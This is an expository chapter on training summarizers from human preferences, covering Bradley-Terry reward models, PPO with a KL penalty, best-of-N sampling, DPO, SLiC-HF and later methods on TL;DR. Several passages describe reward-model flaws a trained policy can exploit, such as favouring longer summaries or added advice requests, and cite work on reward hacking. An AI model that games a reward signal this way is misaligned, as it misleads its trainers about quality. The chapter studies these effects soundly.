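The difference between two summaries' scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one, not how much better it is. If 73% of raters prefer summary A to summary B, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. A clumsy phrase that nearly every rater notices can therefore lower a summary's score more than a false claim that half of them miss.

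Giving each summary one score also fixes the odds for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores imply that A beats C 88% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The rule failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that such models differ in only a few details, so people choose between them more consistently.

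Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that reward models may have the same problem, because their training pairs often contain two summaries by the same model. Chatbot Arena scores a whole model across many questions, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one question.

### Making a language model output a score

Stiennon and colleagues built each reward model from a supervised summarizer. A language model converts its input text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer normally uses to predict the next token. The researchers added a new layer, with random initial weights, that combines these numbers into a single score. The network takes a post followed by a summary and outputs the score.

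For each comparison, the network scores both summaries, and training adjusts the network to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss. Starting from a summarizer matters because the network can already relate a summary to its post, which it could hardly learn from tens of thousands of human choices. The researchers ran the training from 3 to 10 different random starts, using each comparison once per run, and kept the version that best predicted human choices it had not trained on.

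The trained reward model doesn't need a reference, so it can score a new summary of any post. But it gives one score for the whole summary, which doesn't show which words lowered the score.

### Two early attempts

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used ratings that other researchers had collected for 500 CNN/DM articles. Each article had five summaries, four by models and one the reference, and five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1. The paper compared two ways of learning from these ratings. One was to train a network to predict the average rating. The other was to form ten pairs from each article's five summaries and apply the Bradley-Terry loss.

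Learning from pairs worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly, with a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.51 compared with 0.49. ROUGE-1 reached only 0.29. It was also worse at picking out good summaries, defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that also ranked in the top two for their article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this standard, compared with 56% for the learned score. The learned score did better even though it used only the article and the summary, without the reference that ROUGE relies on.

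Ziegler and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and about 60,000 human choices for each of TL;DR and CNN/DM. Raters picked the best of four summaries, so they compared more summaries for each document they read. They kept judging new summaries as the summarizer trained, and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on all the choices so far.

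The summarizer learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM, though it skipped greetings and other irrelevant openings. Raters preferred its summaries to the references in 96% of TL;DR cases and 84% of CNN/DM cases, but they preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of the source, to its summaries.

Summaries from the model that copied were more often accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 from each dataset and found 26 accurate ones on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/DM, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Still, accuracy alone can hardly explain why raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that many raters mainly checked for copied sentences because this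 was quick.

The agreement figures fit the suspicion that the hired raters shared a shortcut. On TL;DR, the raters agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time, and random picks from four options would agree 25% of the time. However, the paper's main text gives the agreement between raters and researchers as 46%, which weakens this evidence.

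Because Ziegler and colleagues collected choices during training, the reward model might already have trained on a poor rater's choices by the time quality checks identified that rater. They recommended collecting data in separate batches. They also suggested asking raters to describe a summary's faults, since two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that the summary has both.

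### Collecting better comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, unlike the earlier study, and supervised their raters much more closely. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote detailed instructions that listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, conciseness and matching the post's style.

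During paid training, new raters sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They paid by the hour, so raters had no direct incentive to rush. About 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared set, which the researchers used to measure agreement, give feedback and dismiss the weakest performers. Raters could also ask questions in a shared chat room.

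Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries and produced 64,832 comparisons on TL;DR. According to the paper's breakdown, about 44% of the pairs include a reference summary. Models wrote both summaries in the rest, and in about 41% of all pairs the same model wrote both.

On pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). Raters therefore matched a researcher's judgments about as well as another researcher would, but the difference is too small, given these errors, to show that they did better. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

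Agreement varied with the difficulty of the pair. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same feedback-trained model. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Much of the original disagreement may have come from oversights rather than firm differences in taste, although discussion also encourages people to compromise.

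Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers collected only one choice for most pairs to cover more summaries with the same budget. Discarding choices that raters felt less sure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

The new raters gave low ratings to TL;DR summaries made of a post's opening sentences. On CNN/DM, however, they still preferred lead-3 to the references, rating its overall quality 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. To check whether this was another shortcut, the researchers examined the 20 of 143 comparisons in which lead-3 had won by at least 3 points. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and added information that the article lacked in 10. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable, so some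 of the earlier raters' preference for copied news sentences may have been justified too.

The raters learned what the researchers considered a good TL;DR summary, and the reward model learned that standard from the raters' comparisons. The raters' high agreement with the researchers therefore does not show that everyone would judge the summaries the same way.

### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, doubling the largest dataset to 128,000 comparisons would have added only about one point.

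The researchers then tested the two main reward models on pairs in which one summary should clearly be better. For the first test, raters created the pairs by making small edits to improve existing summaries. The researchers constructed the other pairs.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model correct | 6.7B reward model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a rater's improvement | Before it | 79.4% | 82.8% |
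| Original | People's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences, in order | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference for an embarrassing story | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

Other raters, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the improved summary 84.1% of the time, so the larger reward model came close to human performance. Both models also reliably detected swapped roles, which ROUGE largely misses.

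The models made cruder errors in the last two tests. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher with a pointless request for advice added at the end. Such requests are common in the relationship posts that dominate TL;DR, so the model probably learned to associate them with good summaries. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was worse than the smaller one at penalizing a repeated title.

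The reward model can rank two summaries correctly but by only a small margin. One summary of a post about an old crush said that the writer didn't like the girl, and a rater corrected it to say that he still liked her. The correction reversed the meaning but raised the score by only 0.64. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of that size predicts that about 65% of raters would choose the corrected version. Another correction lowered the score by the same amount.

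The reward models also favoured longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary longer, the larger model and the human raters both preferred it about 89% of the time. When an improvement made it shorter, the raters preferred it 76.4% of the time and the model only 62.6%. A summarizer trained to maximize this score can therefore gain from adding words even when people would prefer a shorter summary.

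### ROUGE and probability as predictors

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different scores predicted an individual rater's choice between two summaries. Both summaries came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so a score could not do well just by being higher for a better model's summaries. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | TL;DR, 1.3B supervised model | TL;DR, 6.7B supervised model | TL;DR, 6.7B feedback-trained model | CNN/DM, 6.7B supervised model |
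|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Log probability under the 6.7B supervised TL;DR model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did. It can match or exceed an individual rater because training on thousands of choices averages out some of the raters' inconsistencies. A majority vote of several raters usually predicted the choice better than either the model or a single rater.

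Maximum likelihood training raises the log probability of reference summaries, but log probability predicted raters' choices poorly. Between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, raters chose the one to which that model assigned the higher log probability only 54.3% of the time. This is probably partly because total probability favours short texts. The more probable summary was the shorter one in over 70% of these pairs, whereas raters slightly preferred longer ones. Dividing log probability by length might have improved the result.

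On pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained model, ROUGE and log probability predicted which summary raters preferred no better than chance. The reward model still did better than chance, although these pairs were harder to judge and raters agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. ROUGE can detect some differences between mediocre summaries, but it stops being useful once the summaries are good enough that the remaining differences have little to do with how many words they share with the reference.

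The news column shows how well the reward model, trained only on TL;DR comparisons from Reddit, transfers to news. It agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). But always choosing the longer summary matched raters 62.4% of the time, so the model did only about four points better.

Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that this study did not compare its reward models with automatic scores based on similarity of meaning. Such scores might have beaten ROUGE, but Böhm and colleagues' results suggest that the difference would have been small. In their tests, two scores of this kind, which compared each summary with the reference, had rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 with human ratings, only slightly above ROUGE-1 and well below the learned score.

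### Later evidence

Reward models today mostly score general chatbot answers, and their accuracy still varies widely. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of answers where people clearly preferred one. Depending on the subject, a proprietary model matched the human preference 72% to 88% of the time, and a public one 57% to 71%. Both did best on mathematics. The tests did not include summaries.

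For summaries, Gehrmann tested only faithfulness. He gave several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the human annotators' instructions and asked them whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its article. All of them predicted the annotators' answers less well than an older model fine-tuned on judgments from the same dataset. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human annotators, so the two models seem to share tendencies that people do not. Newer models may do better, and some of the gap may exist because the fine-tuned model had learned quirks in the annotations.

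Length also remains a problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that people choose longer answers more often, which teaches reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. It cites an estimate that a rule favouring longer answers reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large collections of chatbot comparisons. It is unclear how much of this preference is mistaken. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often have good reason to rate fuller summaries higher, so removing every link between length and score could remove part of what they value.

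TL;DR is still a common test for new training methods, but AI models now often judge the summaries. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for comparing summaries whose definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage closely follow the 2020 instructions to raters. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains summarizers against a TL;DR reward model with 2.8 billion parameters and has GPT-4 compare their summaries with the original references. Using an AI judge is far cheaper than hiring and training raters, but if the judge overlooks unsupported claims, any reward model trained on its choices will learn to overlook them too.

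## Training a summarizer against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues used the reward model's scores to improve the summarizer through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The program, called the policy, is here the summarizer, and each action is its choice of the next token. Later researchers derived simpler training methods from the same mathematics.

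### The training loop

The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy samples a summary for each of several hundred posts.
2. The reward model gives each finished summary a score, r.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, which leaves R = r − β log (policy probability ÷ supervised probability).
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make summaries with a high R more probable.

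Suppose the reward model gives "Storm closes two coastal schools" a score of 1. In the earlier example, the supervised model gave this sentence a probability of 0.002. If the policy now gives it 0.02, the log of the ratio is 2.30. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.12, so R is 0.88.

None of these steps needs a reference summary, so the researchers could train on posts whose own summaries were too short, too long or too crude to imitate. That gave them about 288,000 posts, compared with 123,000 that had usable references.

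*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a summarizer, a separate value network predicts the reward each unfinished summary will eventually earn. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted, which have a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of tokens that led to a worse one. One large step based on a few samples can ruin a policy, so PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the summary. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further in that direction brings no more gain. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to more than 0.12 brings no extra gain until the policy has written fresh summaries. This limit also makes it safe to reuse each batch of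 summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over theirs. On seven robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

Negative advantages let training push the policy away from its own mistakes. If the policy adds "on Thursday" to the storm summary and the score drops, "Thursday" becomes less probable. But the score covers the whole summary, so "Storm" and "closes" may become less probable too. The policy has to write many summaries, some with an invented day and some without, before the effect on the other words averages out.

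The method takes a lot of compute. Ziegler and colleagues had used shared parameters for the policy and the value network. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two networks because updates to the value network could damage the policy early in training, and the separated version earned higher rewards. The loop therefore uses four large networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and a frozen copy of the supervised model. Each training run covered a million sampled summaries and took about 320 GPU-days for the model with 6.7 billion parameters.

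### What the KL penalty is for

The penalty, averaged over the summaries the policy writes, equals β times the KL divergence from the policy to the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of summary. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, because the scores may be meaningless for very different text. The penalty restricts how far the policy drifts over the whole run, in addition to PPO's own limit on how far it moves in one update.

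The final policies still ended up far from the supervised model, with a divergence of 18 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion. At 14 nats, a typical summary from the policy is about a million times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model. For a 40-token summary, that averages to a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

### The policy that training aims for

The best possible policy under this penalty has an exact formula. For a given document, let p(y) be the probability that the supervised model gives to summary y, and π(y) the probability that the policy gives it. Training tries to maximize the average of R:

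Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln (π(y) / p(y)) ]

Now define a new distribution

p\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible summaries, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln (p\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the average, the p(y) terms cancel and leave

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln (π(y) / p\*(y))

The policy has no effect on the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from π to p\*, which is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore p\*, which is obtained by multiplying each of the supervised model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescaling.

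Suppose the supervised model can write only three summaries of a post, one dull, one false and one good.

| Summary | Reward | Supervised probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| False | −2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Good | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1 for the dull summary, 0.14 for the false one and 2.72 for the good one. The products are 0.50, 0.041 and 0.544, and dividing each by their total of 1.084 gives the fourth column. The dull summary keeps nearly half of the probability because dropping it would incur too large a penalty. A policy that always wrote the good summary would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The unchanged supervised model has no penalty and scores higher, at −0.40. The best policy scores 0.08.

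Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 3 means that raters prefer the good summary to the false one by odds of 20 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the two summaries' probabilities by those odds, from 0.67 to 13.4. Halving β squares the multiplier. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is the odds raised to the 20th power, so a reward difference of 0.1, or a preference of only 52.5%, would multiply the ratio by 7.4. A real training run only approximates this ideal, but the formula shows that when β is small, the reward model must estimate even small differences accurately.

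### Serious errors now cost more

The likelihood loss penalizes a wrong name and an awkward synonym equally if writers use both equally rarely. Suppose the reward model scores a summary with the wrong name −2 and one with the awkward synonym −0.1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 0.14 and 0.90 before normalization, so the summary with the wrong name becomes much less likely relative to the awkward one.

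The formula also removes the pressure to reproduce bad references. In the earlier calculation, where 10% of the references were bad, the model that almost never wrote a bad summary had the highest loss. A policy that stops writing the bad 10% and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.005 points of reward. It is this small because the KL divergence is averaged over the summaries the policy writes, whereas the likelihood loss is averaged over the human references, including the bad ones.

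This works only if the reward model penalizes the wrong name. And because the formula only multiplies the supervised model's probabilities, training may still not produce a good summary that the supervised model would almost never write.

### The results from 2020

As mentioned earlier, a feedback-trained model had a 61% win rate against the TL;DR references, compared with 43% for a much larger supervised model. The feedback-trained model had 1.3 billion parameters, and a version with 6.7 billion did even better.

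One of the paper's examples, which the researchers chose because it is short, is a post by a 20-year-old man about his first real date, a trip to the beach. He says he once had a girlfriend for three years but they never went on dates. In his own summary, he calls it a "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which suggests a recent breakup. The supervised model's summary omits that this is his first date. The feedback-trained model's summary is somewhat longer and mentions the first date, the cycling trip, his nerves and his request for tips.

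To measure the effect of the extra length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from the two systems being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the feedback-trained models' win rates against the references by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model.

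Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four. The largest gain was in coverage. The differences in coherence were smaller, as expected given that every model already scored highly on it. The larger feedback-trained model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. Its ROUGE scores were slightly lower than the supervised model's, so it had improved by moving away from the references' wording. It also hadn't learned to copy, unlike the summarizers of Ziegler and colleagues. About 46% of its word pairs matched the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

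These results show that the model beat Reddit users' own hurried summaries, a lower standard than good professional writing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had people rate human reference summaries and summaries from five much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, and trailed GPT and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew when the human summaries were freshly written.

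Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on CNN/DM news articles without further training.

| Summaries of CNN/DM articles | Average length in characters | Overall quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on TL;DR, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback-trained on TL;DR, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on CNN/DM, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 |
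| T5, supervised on CNN/DM, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Human feedback on Reddit summaries closed most of the gap in scores between a model that had never trained on news summaries and one of the same size that had, even though the feedback-trained model's summaries were little more than half as long. The researchers suggested that this model would score higher if it wrote longer summaries, and estimated a gain of 0.87 points for each extra 100 characters. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the typical variation in the length of its summaries, which was only about 30 characters. Copying the first three sentences of an article still scored higher than every model in the table.

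### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The supervised model generates N summaries of the same document, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

In the three-summary example, best-of-N returns the good summary if at least one of the N samples is good, which has probability 1 − 0.8^N. It returns the false summary only if all N samples are false.

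| Method | Dull | False | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Best of 6 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.75 |

A larger N thus has much the same effect as a smaller β. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, cite proofs that best-of-N is nearly optimal for maximizing reward under a KL constraint, so the close match is not specific to these numbers. They also consider best-of-N too cautious, because it can only choose among texts the supervised model already writes. Their own method starts from such texts and repeatedly adjusts their numerical representations in the direction that raises the reward, which can produce outputs the supervised model would almost never generate.

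Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change which sample it picks. This makes it convenient for comparing scoring methods. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare ROUGE with their reward models, and raters found the summaries picked by ROUGE clearly worse.

The divergence of best-of-N sampling from the supervised model is ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512. Reaching the 14 nats of the larger PPO policy would take more than three million samples per post. Yet raters judged best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be about equally good, so PPO drifted much further for the same benefit. PPO's advantage is that its extra computation happens once, during training, whereas best-of-N has to generate and score N summaries for every document.

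### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on human comparisons with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and reads it backwards. If every reward function leads to a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward function, namely

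r(y) = β ln (π(y) / p(y)) + β ln Z

Nobody can calculate Z for a real summarizer, because it is a sum over every possible summary. But Z is the same for all summaries of a document, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. The probability that a rater prefers summary A to summary B becomes

σ( β ln (π(A)/p(A)) − β ln (π(B)/p(B)) )

The DPO loss is the negative log of this probability for the summary the rater chose. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, except that the scores come from the summarizer's probabilities.

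The three-summary example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of the good summary from 0.20 to 0.501 and cut that of the false one from 0.30 to 0.037. The logs of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.92 and −2.08, which differ by 3, as do the rewards of 1 and −2.

Each DPO training step pushes up the log probability of the chosen summary and pushes down that of the rejected one. Each pair's weight in the update depends on how wrong the policy currently is about it. At the start, the policy equals the supervised model, so all the implied rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the policy's implied rewards strongly favour the chosen summary, the pair has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries'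 log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen summary becomes less probable, provided the rejected summary's log probability falls by more.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues released, starting from a supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the TL;DR references about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best sampling setting. DPO's best result also beat best-of-N's. When the models sampled more randomly, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. On CNN/DM articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

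The researchers also asked people to compare several systems directly with PPO, which provides a check on GPT-4's judgments. They wrote two versions of GPT-4's instructions, and in one they also asked which summary was more concise.

| Summaries compared with PPO's | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4, asked about conciseness | Preferred by GPT-4, simple question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 54% | 47% |
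| Supervised model | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 17% | 12% | 13% |

People preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 responses, which gives a standard error of about 3 points if the responses are independent. GPT-4's preference depended on the wording of the question, and it favored PPO when asked the simple version. With either wording, GPT-4 also chose the supervised model less often than people did. The human result is reasonable evidence that DPO beat this particular PPO model, but weaker evidence about PPO in general, since people preferred this PPO model to its supervised starting point only 57% of the time.

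### SLiC-HF

A few months of work elsewhere had produced another method that avoids reinforcement learning. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained the summarizer with the loss

max(0, δ − ln π(better) + ln π(worse)) − λ ln π(target)

The first part is zero once the better summary's log probability exceeds the worse one's by a margin δ. With δ = 1, as in the paper's experiments, training stops pushing a pair apart when the better summary is 2.7 times as probable. The second part is the ordinary likelihood loss on a target summary. Like the KL penalty, it keeps the model close to its starting point, but it doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

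The pairs can come directly from human comparisons, but those comparisons involve summaries by other models. When Zhao and colleagues trained on them, their model's summaries kept getting longer. Training was more stable when the supervised model wrote eight summaries of each post and a second model, trained on the human comparisons, ranked them in a knockout tournament. This ranking model, which reads two summaries together and picks the better one, predicted human choices with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for a reward model of the same size that scored one summary at a time.

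For the main results, crowd workers saw four summaries of each of 100 posts, and by majority vote they chose SLiC-HF's as the best for 73% of the posts. They chose the reference for 13%, and the summaries from the supervised model and a further fine-tuned version of it for 5% each. They marked 96.6% of SLiC-HF's summaries as factual, compared with 94.2% of the references, but with only 100 posts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

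Zhao and colleagues then compared their 770-million-parameter summarizer with summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from their PPO model. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when it was trained with the ranking model and 56% of the time when it was trained with the reward model, but the second lead was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were also 4 to 5 words longer than PPO's, which averaged 33 words, and the two methods performed about equally on summaries of similar length. Matching a PPO model about eight times as large is still a strong result, although the model that ranked the training pairs had 11 billion parameters.

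### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work tested on TL;DR simplifies PPO or makes it less sensitive to errors in the reward model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training models to reason, removes the value network. The policy writes several summaries of the same post, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0, −2 and 1, the advantages are 0.27, −1.34 and 1.07. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that reward models are better at ordering summaries than at measuring how far apart they are. Their method therefore keeps only the ranks, giving the best summary an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values between. On TL;DR, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached GRPO's final reward early in training. A language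 model judge then preferred its summaries to those of the fully trained GRPO model 52% of the time, so the main benefit was speed. Using only ranks also discards some of the information that the likelihood loss lacked, because a false claim and a clumsy phrase count equally if each puts its summary last in its group.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, replace the single quality score with the probability that people prefer one text to another, which allows for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). They train the policy to win as many comparisons as possible even if the estimated probabilities are somewhat wrong. With language models from outside the experiment as judges, the policy's TL;DR summaries beat those of a similar method without protection against such errors in five of six set-ups.

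Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, took the poor summaries that a trained policy wrote for 500 posts and searched for the human comparisons most likely to have caused them. They then partly reversed the reward model's training on those comparisons and trained the policy further. GPT-4 preferred the policies' summaries to those of the supervised model 68% to 71% of the time before this step and 73% to 80% of the time afterwards.

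Some studies also replace human comparison labels with a model's. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with 125 million parameters to label the training pairs for one with 13 billion, and gave more weight to pairs on which the small model was more confident. Judged by GPT-4, the small model's labels were about as useful as people's. With three DPO-style losses, GPT-4 preferred the resulting TL;DR summaries over those of the supervised model in 53%, 63% and 61% of comparisons. With human labels, the figures were 56%, 60% and 57%.

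Win rates depend heavily on which model judges the summaries. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used three models to judge the same trained summarizers. Its own method had a win rate of 60.0% according to the reward model that had also labelled its training data, 78.5% according to GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% according to Gemma 3. A version of GRPO got 21.0%, 28.6% and 13.3% from the same judges, in the same order. All three ranked the two methods the same way, so comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the win rates, and win rates from different studies can't be compared. Small tests add uncertainty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) introduced an alternative to PPO for the same penalized objective, and GPT-4o mini preferred its summaries, but the test used only 32 posts.

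Human ratings have become rare in this work. *HAEPO* (2025) is an exception, with average ratings of 4.4 and 4.3 for its method on two small models, 3.9 and 4.0 for GRPO, and 3.5 and 3.7 for DPO. Individual averages varied by as much as 1.2 points. None of the three methods was trained on human comparisons. The reward for HAEPO and GRPO combined overlap with the reference, similarity of meaning and closeness in length, while DPO learned to prefer the reference to the model's own summary.

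## Whether the gain comes from reinforcement learning or from better data

Stiennon and colleagues compared a model trained on thousands of hours of paid human judgments with one trained on summaries that Reddit users had written for free. They acknowledged that, for a fair test, raters would have had to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries to fine-tune a supervised model, but they considered this too expensive.

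The gain could therefore have three sources. The comparisons may carry better information about quality than the Reddit summaries. The model may benefit from training on its own summaries. Or training to maximize a score instead of imitating references may help in itself.

### Paying people to write or to compare

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, while training models to summarize novels. The same trained raters both wrote summaries of passages from the early parts of books and chose between pairs of model summaries. The researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 of the human summaries. They then gave the 5,000- and 10,000-summary versions a round of reinforcement learning, using about 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons respectively.

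A comparison took raters a third as long as writing a summary, so the table expresses rater time in comparisons.

| Human summaries | Comparisons | Rater time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 30,000 | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 | none | 60,000 | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | Clearly better than the row above |

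These supervised models learned from summaries by trained, paid writers, so poor references can't explain the whole gain from human feedback. Length is also a less likely explanation here than on TL;DR, because raters were told to judge each summary's quality given its length. Adding more human summaries helped less and less, while adding more comparisons continued to help.

The experiment does not show why comparisons helped. Raters compared summaries written by the same supervised model that the researchers later trained further, so the feedback concerned that model's particular mistakes. Reinforcement learning also changed the objective and had the model learn from its own summaries.

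### When a reward model should make no difference

Swamy and colleagues kept the human data fixed and asked why training a reward model first should beat DPO, which trains the summarizer directly on the comparisons. A reward model can lose information about the raters' choices but cannot add any, and sampling more summaries from the summarizer doesn't reveal anything new about what people prefer.

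A small example shows why the two methods can give the same result. Suppose only two summaries of a post are possible, and raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If reinforcement learning uses an entropy bonus (a bonus for varied output) with a weight of 1 instead of the KL penalty, the best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to exp(reward), so A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2.

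Direct training uses the summarizer's own log probabilities as the scores. The Bradley-Terry probability that raters prefer A is then

σ(ln π(A) − ln π(B)) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Fitting this to the raters' choices also gives A a probability of 0.8.

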